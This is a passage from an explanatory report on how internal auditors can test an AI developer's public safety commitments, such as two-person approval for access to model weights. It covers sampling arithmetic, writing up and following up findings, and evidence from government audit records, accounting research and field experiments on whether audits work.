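Suppose that a proportion p of all accesses broke the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen access complied is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all complied is (1 − p)^n. The auditors want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that they are unlikely to see a clean sample if the breach rate is really p:

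(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 5% the result is 58.4, so the auditors need to check 59 accesses. If all 59 had two valid approvals, the auditors can state with 95% confidence that the breach rate was below 5%.

Five percent of 4,000 accesses is 200, so the auditors have not ruled out that staff broke the rule well over a hundred times. To lower the limit to 1%, or 40 accesses, they would need a sample of 299 with no violations.

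Now suppose that 3 of the 59 accesses lacked a second approval. The rate in the sample is about 5.1%, but the true rate could be higher, because the sample may happen to contain unusually few breaches. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a sample of 59 would contain three breaches or fewer only 5% of the time. Writing C(59, k) for the number of ways to choose k accesses out of 59, the auditors solve this equation for p:

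Sum over k = 0, 1, 2, 3 of C(59, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(59 − k) = 0.05

The answer is about 12.6%, or roughly 500 of the 4,000 accesses. The board can use this figure to judge how bad the problem could be. The auditors didn't need it to decide whether the company had kept its promise, because the first exception had already shown that it hadn't.

Small samples are least useful when breaches are rare. If only 4 of the 4,000 accesses broke the rule, the breach rate p is 0.1%, and the chance that a sample of 59 contains at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^59, or about 5.7%. About 94 times out of 100, the auditors would miss all four and report in good faith that they had found no exceptions.

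The chance of catching a breach rises slowly with sample size. The auditors would have to check about 2,100 accesses, more than half the log, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the four breaches. The simple formula gives nearly 3,000 because it assumes auditors can draw the same access twice, though this makes almost no difference for small samples. If there were just one breach, the chance of catching it would equal the share of the log they check, so they would need to check 3,800 entries for the same 95% chance.

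Sampling suits promises that allow some failures, such as answering 95% of safety reports within a week. A single breach would break a promise about "every" access, so auditors need to check every log entry. This needn't take long, since a short script can list each access that didn't have two valid approvals beforehand. The IIA encourages auditors to use software that can test a whole population.

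A script can't detect whether the approvers were paying attention. If someone accepts every request within five seconds, the log will look perfect. The auditors might sample 59 requests, read the reasons given for each and interview the approvers. A sample works here because the auditors want to know whether careless approval is common, and a few cases would not change the answer. The interviews may be less informative than the log because, as Homewood and colleagues warn, employees don't always speak freely to reviewers.

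The auditors must set out their tests in a work programme, which the chief audit executive approves before they begin. If they use a sample, the IIA advises them to record the population, the sample size, the method and whether they can project the results to the whole population. Any later change also needs prompt approval, which makes it harder to shrink a sample after an awkward early result.

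### Writing up the finding

Suppose the script lists four accesses with only one approval. The auditors investigate and discover that in each case an on-call engineer used an emergency override. They write up the finding like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Two authorised employees other than the requester approve each access before it happens. |
| Condition | In 4 of 4,000 accesses, only one person had approved. All four went through the emergency override. |
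| Cause | The override accepts a single approval, even from the engineer making the request, and nobody reviews its use. |
| Effect | An on-call engineer could copy the weights without anyone else knowing. The company's public statement was untrue. |
| Rating | High |
| Agreed action | Remove the override and keep enough approvers on call at all hours. |
| Owner and date | Head of security, 30 September |

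The cause deserves the most care because it determines the choice of action. If the auditors had stopped at "the engineers did not obtain a second approval", the head of security might only have sent a reminder. The IIA recommends asking repeatedly why the gap exists. The engineers had one approval because the override accepted a single approval. It did so because the team that built it was preparing for outages and had never heard of the public commitment. Other teams may also be building systems without knowing what the company has promised.

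Auditors must work with management to identify root causes where possible, but they need to test management's explanation like any other claim.

Like the scores in the audit plan, the rating depends on likelihood and impact. The head of security could point out that the company followed the rule in 99.9% of cases. The IIA allows for this argument, since one of its examples of satisfactory control is staff handling a certain percentage of transactions correctly. But the company told the public "every", and the public never agreed to a tolerance. The auditors should therefore report that the company broke its commitment and use the rating to show how dangerous the breach was.

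A breach with a low rating may not reach the board. Auditors must report significant risks as findings but can use their judgment about lesser ones. A harmless breach of a published commitment could go unreported unless the chief audit executive decides that every such breach counts as a finding.

The head of security may also insist that the promise was never meant to cover emergencies. The auditors must then follow an established procedure that lets both sides explain their positions and reach a resolution. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, the 2017 standards contained no explicit guidance on disagreements about recommendations or action plans. The final report may include a statement from each side. It must also explain any limits on the audit's scope and give the auditors' conclusion on whether the controls work. The auditors' working papers must let another competent person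 repeat the tests and get the same results, which helps if someone later disputes the finding.

### Tracking, proof and retesting

Managers are responsible for carrying out the agreed action, and Standard 15.2 requires the auditors to confirm that they have done so. The auditors must ask about progress, record the status of each action in a tracking system and carry out follow-up assessments based on risk. A significant finding calls for more checking than a minor one.

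The accountancy body ACCA's *A brief guide to follow up* describes several ways to follow up corrective actions. Auditors can check each action when management reports it complete, which gives the audit committee timely information but makes the workload hard to predict. They can check the actions together in a periodic follow-up audit, which is easier to schedule but leaves the committee with older information. Or management can track its own progress, with the auditors checking that its reports to the committee are accurate and complete. This takes the least audit time, but if the reports prove unreliable, the auditors will probably have to check the actions themselves. For a serious weakness in the protection of model weights, it makes sense to check the action as soon as management reports it complete.

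ACCA says that auditors can't rely on management's word that it has carried out an action. They need suitable evidence and, where relevant, a test of whether the new arrangement works.

Suppose the head of security reports on 25 September that the override is gone. The auditors inspect the system's settings, try to use the override and fail. They then wait three months, during which staff open the weights about 1,000 times, and run the script again. It lists no breaches.

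The clean quarter is only weak evidence that the correction worked. Before the correction, there was one breach for every 1,000 accesses. If breaches were still happening at random at that rate, the chance of none in a quarter with 1,000 accesses would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The auditors would need about 3,000 accesses without a breach, or nine months, to bring that chance down to 5%. Their failed attempt to use the override is better evidence, though it wouldn't reveal a different way around the rule. ACCA advises auditors to agree with management in advance on how to report actions that are complete but still need testing over time.

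If 30 September passes and the override is still there, the auditors must obtain an explanation from management, document it and discuss the matter with the chief audit executive. The board should hear about it too. ACCA recommends that progress reports to the audit committee and senior management include missed and revised deadlines, particularly those revised repeatedly. The tracking system therefore needs to keep the original date. If the head of security moves the deadline to December and then to March, and the system shows only the latest date, the action will not appear overdue.

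### When management accepts the risk

Managers may also decide not to correct the fault. The head of security might conclude that engineers need the override during an outage and that a theft is unlikely. Delay can amount to the same decision. Standard 15.2 requires the chief audit executive to determine whether senior management's delay or inaction means it has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates.

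Standard 11.5 governs what happens next. Its text appears in the State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Lesson 13*, part of a review course for internal auditors in Illinois. The chief audit executive should first try to agree on a new plan with the managers responsible for the risk. If that fails, the chief audit executive must discuss the matter with senior management, then take it to the board if senior management doesn't resolve it. The board then decides how to address it with management. The chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk.

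The accompanying guidance recommends recording the risk, management's reasons for not acting, the date of the discussion and who accepted the risk. If somebody later steals the weights, the company can look up who decided to keep the override and why.

This procedure is an imperfect fit for published commitments because it depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to take. If the chief audit executive judges that four uses of the override a year are tolerable, Standard 11.5 doesn't require a report to the board, even though the company's public statement is untrue. If the board does hear of the risk and accepts it, the standard doesn't require the directors to tell the public.

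A company may have good reason to keep an emergency override, but it should amend its promise openly or disclose the exceptions. The chief audit executive has some grounds to press for this, because the guidance reproduced by the State Internal Audit Advisory Board lists harm to the organisation's reputation and to its stakeholders among the possible effects of excessive risk.

### Closed on paper

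An agreed action can go through the whole follow-up process without fixing the fault. Suppose the action had been to update the access procedure and remind staff of it. The head of security sends the auditors the new procedure and a copy of the reminder. Both are genuine, so the auditors close the action even though the override still works.

Suppose the corrective action was to obtain the missing approval within a day of any emergency access. Every log entry will show two approvals, and a script that only counts them will report full compliance. But an approval given after the access can't stop someone from copying the weights during it. To notice the problem, the auditors have to compare the time of each approval with the time of the access.

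The best protection is to decide how the correction will be tested at the time the action is agreed. Auditors can try to disprove a result such as "nobody can open the weights with fewer than two approvals", rather than just confirming paperwork such as "procedure updated". ACCA likewise expects auditors to check both that an action is complete and that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A test of the result is still useful if management substitutes a different action, which the IIA permits if the auditors agree that it is at least satisfactory.

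Management can even close the finding without changing the override. A finding is a gap between a criterion and what the auditors observed, and the IIA says one purpose of corrective action is to resolve that difference. Changing the criterion does this just as well as changing the conduct. Suppose the company edits its website to promise that two people approve "every routine access". Emergency accesses no longer break the commitment, so next year's script leaves them out and the tracking system shows the finding as resolved, even though the on-call engineer can still copy the weights alone.

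Last year's commitment still applies to last year's accesses, and the auditors can keep the finding open while the risk remains, because the risk of theft doesn't depend on how the commitment is worded. If the board knowingly accepts the narrower commitment, the auditors can close the finding as "commitment changed" and count it separately from findings that management corrected, so that the directors can see how many faults the company fixed and how many promises it cut back.

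## What records, company data and surveys show

Companies rarely publish what their internal auditors find or whether managers act on it. Most of the evidence on whether internal audit works therefore comes from public bodies that publish these records, confidential data that companies have shared with researchers, and surveys of auditors. Little of this evidence directly concerns public promises.

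### How often organisations act on audits

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, makes recommendations and later counts how many the agencies have implemented. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, against a target of 80%.

The figure for 2024 was 70%, but GAO measured it over a shorter period. Through 2024, GAO counted the recommendations agencies had implemented after four years. In 2025 it began to allow five. If the method is otherwise unchanged, both figures cover recommendations from fiscal year 2020, and the extra seven points in 2025 come from those that agencies implemented in the fifth year. The four-year rate stayed between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023, then dropped markedly to 70% in 2024. Only a four-year figure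 for 2025 would show whether the decline continued.

GAO says that the government's problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, which slows them down. This may well be right, and a note under the figures discloses the change. Still, GAO missed a standard it had set itself, relaxed it and gave a plausible reason, much as Anthropic had done with the interval between its tests.

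The European Court of Auditors, the external auditor of the European Union, follows up its recommendations after about four years. Its *Our activities in 2025* (2026) reports that EU institutions had implemented more than 75% of the recommendations from 2021 "fully or in most respects", so the figure can include recommendations that were not fully implemented. The US Government Accountability Office's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* also gives a combined rate in its series on wasteful overlap between federal programmes, counting items that agencies and Congress have addressed fully or partially.

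| Recommendations | Number | Wider count | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors, 2021 annual report | 24 | 80% | 67% |
| European Court of Auditors, 2021 special reports | 234 | 76% | 57% |
| GAO, overlap and duplication, 2011 to March 2026 | 2,148 | 77% | 72% |

EU institutions had fully implemented little more than half of the recommendations in the special reports. Implementing a recommendation in "most respects" may be enough when the goal is a better-run spending programme, but it is not enough for a promise that two people approve every access to model weights, because an attacker needs only one gap in compliance.

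GAO and the European Court of Auditors are both external auditors, so their figures are evidence about follow-up, not about the independence of internal audit. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and the agencies GAO audits can't dismiss its head or remove an audit from its plan. Most of its reports are public. Even with these advantages, about a quarter of its recommendations have not been carried out after five years. A company's internal auditors lack this publicity, but they report to a board that can order managers to act, whereas GAO can't order agencies to act. It isn't clear from the figures which of these differences matters more.

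Some internal auditors' work reaches outsiders. The European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) reports on its Internal Audit Service's work in 2025 and goes to the institutions that sign off on the EU budget. A companion *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) covers the individual audits, including one of procurement in the translation department. The Commission issues both documents, so outsiders receive the auditors' results through the organisation that was audited, though this is still more than most companies offer.

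### Easy recommendations and hard ones

A high implementation rate may only mean that the auditors asked for easy things. Suppose they make 100 recommendations. Eighty are easy, such as updating a procedure, and managers implement 90% of them. The other 20 are hard, such as replacing a computer system, and managers implement 25%. Managers have then implemented 72 easy recommendations and 5 hard ones, for an overall rate of 77%.

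The next year, the auditors make 90 easy recommendations and 10 hard ones. Managers are as diligent as before, but the rate rises to about 84%. An audit team can therefore raise its rate by making easier recommendations.

The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. If each hard recommendation in the first year would have removed ten times as much risk as an easy one, carrying out all of them would have removed 80 + 200 = 280 units of risk. Managers removed 72 + 50 = 122 units, or about 44%, so a board that saw only the 77% would overestimate how much risk they had removed.

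A similar pattern may appear in GAO's records. GAO gives some open recommendations priority because they could save large sums, prevent fraud or improve decisions on major issues. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Department of Homeland Security reports that the department had implemented only five of the 39 priority recommendations identified in May 2025. GAO dropped two more because they were no longer valid and added seven, bringing the total back to 39. NASA's overall implementation rate was 72%, but it implemented none of its priority recommendations between August 2025 and July 2026, according to a GAO letter quoted by NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency.

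These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the agencies. GAO selects its priorities from recommendations that are still open, which excludes any that agencies implemented quickly. The two agencies also had only about a year to act, compared with five years for the 77%. The figures therefore don't prove that agencies avoid important work, but they do show that the overall rate can be respectable even when there is almost no progress on the recommendations GAO considers most important.

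GAO estimates that its open recommendations to agencies and Congress could yield between $132 billion and $251 billion in measurable benefits. Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, treats unimplemented recommendations as a lost opportunity to improve government. That holds only if the recommendations were sound. Implementation rates count every recommendation as if it were, so a manager who declines a bad one lowers the rate even though the decision helps the organisation.

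A company's directors would learn more from the age and severity of the audit recommendations still open than from the percentage closed. They might also ask how many of the closed recommendations required managers to do anything they had not already planned.

### Two audits of a department's own targets

Two investigations at the US Department of Veterans Affairs show that auditors can discover broken promises, which implementation rates do not measure. The department's inspector general works inside it but is more independent than a company's chief audit executive, because the president appoints the inspector general and Congress receives the reports.

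The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals, had a policy of giving new mental health patients a full evaluation within 14 days. It publicly reported meeting this target for 95% of them in fiscal year 2011. *Review of Veterans' Access to Mental Health Care* (Office of Inspector General, 2012) put the figure at 49%. The remaining patients waited about 50 days on average.

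Much of the gap came from what was measured. The health administration had measured how long staff took to conduct an evaluation, not how long the patient had waited for one. Auditors who accepted that definition and checked only the arithmetic might have confirmed the 95%. The inspector general instead asked what a patient would understand a 14-day target to mean.

In May 2014, after allegations about a hospital system in Phoenix, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs published an interim report on 226 veterans' first primary care appointments. The department's data showed that these veterans had waited an average of 24 days and that 43% had waited more than 14 days. The inspector general found that the average was 115 days and that about 84% had waited more than 14 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting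 list. Because of these omissions, the managers in Phoenix had understated waiting times in their performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay rises.

These investigations succeeded because the auditors checked the reported figures against individual patients' cases. Scheduling problems had persisted, however, even though the inspector general had issued 18 reports since 2005 identifying them nationally or at particular sites, according to the same interim report.

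Two cases can't show how often auditors catch false claims, because investigations that expose a scandal become well known, while an audit that wrongly clears an organisation looks like any other clean report.

### The charge that audit is a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power offers a general reason to distrust clean reports. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described an "audit explosion" in Britain from the 1980s onwards, as various kinds of audit spread to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. He argued that this growth came more from faith in checking than from evidence that it worked.

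Power argues that auditors can't watch doctors treat patients or teachers teach all day, so they examine the systems by which the organisation monitors itself. He calls this the control of control. To pass, the organisation needs systems that leave a trail, so it produces policies, indicators and signed forms. An auditor can verify these without learning much about the work.

Organisations may respond to this in two ways. Some set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which makes the audit useless. Power calls this decoupling. In others, the audit comes to dictate how people work, which he calls colonisation. The audit can then do harm, because staff concentrate on what the auditors can measure and neglect the rest.

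Power also asks why such audits survive. Audits produce comfort, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that comfort is warranted. When a scandal breaks, people tend to blame the particular auditors or call for more auditing. They seldom conclude that the method failed, so their faith in it is never really tested.

The same could happen with an AI developer's safety framework. The developer could appoint a committee, schedule quarterly reviews and keep complete minutes. Its internal auditors could then confirm that every meeting took place without finding out whether the committee had ever stopped anything.

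Some of Power's critics have disputed the scale of the problem. *In Search of the Audit Society* (Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey, 2000) examined British health care, policing and schools and found a more mixed picture than Power's account suggested. Power's book is also mainly a work of interpretation, which explains how audit could become a ritual but doesn't measure how often it has.

Defenders of audit can also point to practical results as evidence that it is more than a ritual. GAO claims $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025. The largest item, $16.6 billion, came from a government loan programme for businesses hit by the pandemic. After GAO reported that the programme's fraud controls were weak, the agency running it introduced automated screening and turned down ineligible and fraudulent applications. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the following year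 puts the total at $62.5 billion.

These totals deserve some caution because GAO is adding up its own achievements. It requires its staff to document a link between its work and the benefit, and it takes most estimates from other bodies, such as the agency concerned. But the agency might have tightened its controls without the audit, and no one can observe whether it would have.

The hospital investigations support both sides. The 95% figure was the kind of indicator Power criticised, a number that met a target but gave little information about patients. But auditors were also the ones who exposed it. Power's critique applies much more strongly to audits that only check paperwork than to those that test what actually happened.

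### Better auditors and better conduct

Accounting researchers have compared companies with stronger and weaker internal audit functions to see whether the quality of the auditors matters. If internal audit were only a ritual, it shouldn't matter much.

In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) examined whether companies with better internal auditors did less earnings management, which means using the discretion in accounting rules to make profits look better or smoother than they are. They studied 528 company-years of data from 218 companies from 2000 to 2005. Their information on the auditors came from a benchmarking survey run by the IIA.

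They measured audit quality with a composite of six indicators:

- the auditors' average experience
- the share of them with professional certificates
- the hours of training they received
- whether the function reported to the audit committee
- the share of its time that went to financial auditing
- its size compared with others in the industry

Earnings management is hard to observe, so the researchers used two indirect signs. The first is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid in the same period, such as a sale for which the customer has yet to pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from features like its sales growth and equipment, subtract that from the actual figure and treat the remainder as suspicious. The second sign is profits that only just meet or beat stock analysts' forecasts. Companies with higher audit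 quality showed less earnings management on both measures.

Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied actual misconduct by managers rather than suspicious accounts. He also used confidential data from the IIA, and combined indicators of the auditors' competence and objectivity into a score. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have had misconduct, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Companies with misconduct had less competent internal auditors while it was going on, and competence improved after it came to light.

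A composite score can't show which of its components produced an effect. Suppose two companies each meet five of the six conditions listed above. One has expert auditors who report to the chief financial officer. The other's auditors report to the audit committee and lack only formal certificates. Both companies get the same score, although the first company's auditors may be unable to criticise the people who prepare the accounts.

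Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, measured the competence and independence of internal auditors separately at 189 large American companies, then examined the two in combination. Internal audit was associated with better financial reporting when the auditors had both. This fits common sense, since auditors need competence to recognise a problem and independence to report it.

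*The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses* (Lin, Pizzini and colleagues, 2011) studied internal auditing at 214 companies. A material weakness is a serious fault in a company's controls over its financial reporting, which American law requires listed companies to disclose. Companies whose internal auditors monitored the correction of earlier problems were less likely to disclose one, which is some of the most direct company evidence that follow-up matters. Companies with better-educated internal auditors were also less likely to disclose one.

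However, companies whose internal and external auditors coordinated closely were more likely to disclose a material weakness. The researchers took this as a sign that coordination helps to uncover faults. That is reasonable, but it shows that disclosures are hard to interpret, since a company may disclose few weaknesses either because its controls are good or because nobody looked hard enough.

### Auditors who hope to become managers

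Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. Promising employees spend a few years there, learn how the business works and then move into management. The company gets managers who understand controls, and the audit team gets ambitious recruits who might not want a whole career in auditing. But an auditor may soon be working for the manager whose department they are auditing.

In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) combined interviews with company data. They found that companies that rotated internal auditors into management had lower-quality financial reporting than those that didn't. The problem was less serious at companies with other safeguards, such as an effective audit committee.

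External auditors, too, seem to see a risk in using internal audit as a training ground for managers. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found that companies that did this paid higher external audit fees. One explanation is that external auditors trust the internal team's work less and do more of their own.

An AI developer that needs researchers to judge its safety tests might find this choice harder, since few researchers will want to give up research for good. A temporary post in internal audit might attract them, but they would know they would later return to the teams they had audited. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping a permanent chief audit executive and barring people from auditing any team they expect to join.

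### Why these associations may not be effects

The companies in all these studies chose their own auditors, so whatever led some of them to choose good ones may also have kept them honest.

In this invented example, internal audit has no effect on misconduct. Of 1,000 companies, 500 have conscientious boards and 500 have careless ones. Misconduct occurs at 2% of the conscientious companies and 10% of the careless ones. But 80% of the conscientious boards pay for strong internal audit, compared with 20% of the careless boards.

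| | Strong internal audit | Weak internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious boards | 400 companies, 8 with misconduct | 100 companies, 2 with misconduct |
| Careless boards | 100 companies, 10 with misconduct | 400 companies, 40 with misconduct |
| All companies | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |

The upper rows show that strong internal audit had no effect on misconduct, although the bottom row alone suggests that it cut misconduct by more than half. To avoid crediting audit with an effect it didn't have, researchers compare companies with similar boards, as Ege did. But they have to rely on things they can count, such as the number of independent directors, and can't easily measure how much the directors care.

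Causation may also run the other way. Executives who plan to mislead investors have a reason to keep internal audit weak. In that case, poor internal audit would still be a useful warning sign, but hiring better auditors would not make those executives honest.

Researchers can also study only the misconduct that comes to light. Suppose 10% of companies with weak auditors commit misconduct and outsiders learn of a fifth of the cases. The recorded rate is 2%. With strong auditors, only 5% commit misconduct but half of the cases come out, so the recorded rate is 2.5% and the better-audited companies look worse. If this were the main distortion, the true benefit of good auditors would be larger than Ege's results suggest. But strong auditors might also help a company deal with misconduct quietly before any regulator hears of it, which would make the benefit look too large.

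The samples have limits too. The IIA's survey was voluntary, and a company that fills in a long questionnaire about its auditors probably takes them more seriously than most. Much of the data also comes from around 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on financial reporting and companies were changing their auditors, boards and controls all at once.

Finally, these studies concern money, where auditors have settled standards and external auditors check the same figures. The results make it plausible that skilled, independent auditors would also help keep an organisation to a promise to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, but they don't show how much.

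### Pressure to change or drop findings

Miller and Rittenberg (2015) surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America about what happens between an auditor's draft and the final report, something company data can't show. The IIA's research foundation published the results in a book, *The Politics of Internal Auditing*.

Of these, 55% said they had been told at least once to leave out or significantly change an important finding. 49% also said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 32% had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

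The last two figures concern the audit plan, where interference is harder to spot than in a report. If a chief audit executive drops a finding from a report, the auditors who did the work know about it and their papers still contain the evidence, but an audit that never takes place produces no evidence. The third figure shows that executives can also use an audit that looks independent against someone.

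The survey doesn't show how often the pressure worked, because an auditor who refused and one who gave in would both answer yes to the question about changing a finding. The 55% is also a share of chief audit executives, not of audits. Someone who has overseen 20 audits a year for ten years and received one such instruction has had it happen in one audit out of 200. But managers have little reason to interfere with a harmless finding, so that audit was probably among the more important.

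The survey's figures may be too high or too low. Auditors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and some of the orders to suppress findings that they reported may have been, in the manager's view, fair objections to weak findings. On the other hand, auditors who gave in may be reluctant to admit it, even anonymously, and those who lost their jobs for refusing may no longer have been chief audit executives by the time of the survey. The IIA also has an interest in the result, since it campaigns for auditors' independence.

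A larger survey from the same foundation, reported in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* (2016), produced a lower figure. Roughly a quarter of the more than 14,000 internal auditors surveyed around the world said they had experienced pressure to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and others preferred not to answer. The two results are compatible because the larger survey included junior staff, who get less of this pressure since it is usually the chief audit executive who negotiates the final report with senior executives.

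Even the lower figure is too high for a board to assume that its own auditors have not been pressured. Directors could ask the chief audit executive about pressure in their private meetings. They could also occasionally compare draft findings with final ones, since a chief audit executive who has given in to pressure may not say so.

### Which conditions the data support

Competence has the most support in the company data. Prawitt and colleagues and Ege both include it in their measures of internal audit quality, and Ege found it lacking at companies during their years of misconduct. The hospital investigations also required competence, because the inspector general had to recognise that the department was measuring the wrong interval.

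The evidence for independence is more varied. Surveys show that managers try to interfere, and the research on training posts suggests that auditors' career hopes can weaken financial reporting even when nobody gives an order. Abbott and colleagues' results imply that a company gets little from competent auditors who lack independence. But independence doesn't ensure that managers correct the problems auditors find. GAO is more independent than any company's auditors can be, and agencies still leave many of its recommendations open for years.

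In a company, the board is responsible for making managers act on audit findings. There is less direct evidence on board backing. Christ and colleagues found that an effective audit committee helped offset the drawbacks of rotating auditors into management, and Lin and colleagues linked the monitoring of corrections to fewer serious weaknesses. Neither team observed a board ordering a reluctant manager to fix something.

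The evidence that resources matter is the weakest of all. Audit team size is only one of Prawitt and colleagues' six indicators, and a company that spends generously on auditors probably does the same on controls. A team needs some time to audit anything, but none of the figures here show even roughly how many auditors an AI developer's board should hire.

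## What experiments show about auditors and the audited

Companies that hire good auditors may differ from other companies in ways that researchers can't measure. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who faces an audit, who pays the auditor or who receives the report. Large enough groups will contain similar mixes of honest and dishonest people, so a clear difference in results probably comes from what the researchers changed.

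Two large field experiments studied audits of village roads in Indonesia and factories in India. In both, the researchers measured actual conditions themselves, so their findings didn't depend on misconduct coming to light. However, the auditors came from outside the organisations they audited. Experiments with internal auditors are closer to the subject of this report, but they have mostly measured opinions and judgments.

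### The threat of an audit

In 2003, hundreds of villages in Java were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using grants of roughly $8,800 each. Local officials could steal some of the money by billing for materials they never bought or wages they never paid. A government agency audited about 4% of these projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages that raised the chance of an audit to about 100% in 283 of them. Officials there learned this before construction began. Olken randomised whole subdistricts because officials who saw auditors in the next village might have expected a visit too.

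To estimate what the roads had really cost, engineers dug ten samples from each one and measured the materials. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team also built four short test roads from known quantities to learn how much loss was normal. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

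In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. That is a reduction of nearly a third. The estimate is fairly uncertain, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if audits had no effect, and one of Olken's statistical adjustments lowers the estimate from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. But when he included the smaller structures that went with the roads, such as culverts, the effect was about 9 points under every method he tried.

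The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors ordered. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. Some villages were also audited during construction, but Olken found no significant difference between them and the villages that had only received a warning.

Internal auditors might therefore improve conduct by telling staff at the start of the year that they will examine a particular commitment. This would probably work best on people who know they are breaking a rule. The team that built the invented AI developer's emergency override had never heard of the promise, so fear of an audit would not have stopped them, but an announcement might have led them to read it.

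If a company announces which commitments its auditors will examine, staff also learn which they won't. The company could instead tell staff that every commitment has, for example, a one-in-four chance of being audited. Olken suggests that an intermediate probability might achieve most of the benefit at lower cost, but he compared only audit probabilities of 4% and 100%.

### Why a certain audit didn't end the theft

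Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure. In 38% of villages, for instance, officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% they lacked receipts for some expenses. The auditors seldom had enough evidence to prosecute anyone.

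Suppose an official could pocket $1,000 but would lose the equivalent of $3,000 in repayments and disgrace if auditors proved the theft, and that they prove such thefts in one audit out of five. With a 4% chance of an audit, the official's expected loss is 0.04 × 0.2 × $3,000 = $24. If an audit is certain, the expected loss rises to $600, which is still less than the gain. To deter this official, the government would need better evidence or a harsher penalty, because it can't raise the audit rate any further.

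Olken found some support for this explanation. Audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure. He estimates that if those villages were certain to be audited, missing spending would fall to about 6%. Since he didn't assign the election dates at random, this is weaker evidence than the main result.

The result is hard to apply to internal audit, mainly because the penalties differ. In Java, auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where officials had to face their neighbours. Internal auditors usually report to the board in private. If the directors do nothing about a finding, staff have little reason to worry about the next audit.

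The paperwork revealed more about missing spending than Michael Power's criticism of audit as a ritual might suggest. Villages whose records scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' checklist, a typical distance from the average, had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. The auditors' score for the physical quality of the road was not clearly related to missing spending. Auditors can use missing receipts to decide where to look for theft, although missing receipts don't prove it.

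Audits can also shift misconduct to areas that auditors don't check. The auditors in Java didn't examine who got jobs on the project. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. The average for all households was 30%. Olken suspects that officials were replacing stolen cash with favours for their families, although they may have trusted relatives to do the work properly.

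Something similar could happen with the invented developer's promise to report incidents to the board within 72 hours. If auditors check only whether reports are on time, managers can meet the deadline by classifying fewer events as incidents. The auditors would also need to examine events that managers did not report.

Olken tested a cheaper alternative to auditors by asking villagers to monitor the projects. Anonymous comment forms made little difference on average. They reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads did. The neighbourhood heads seem to have given the forms to people likely to praise the project. An internal auditor who surveys staff about a safety promise should therefore choose the recipients rather than let managers choose them.

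### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, and many paid less than it would have cost to take the required measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. Roughly half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

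- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings were above it. Many auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to look odd. This shows in the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

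| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it in their measurements. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories under the new system, where their incentives were different. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked only by attracting more honest firms.

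The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was about half as large, though they argue that those readings were genuine.

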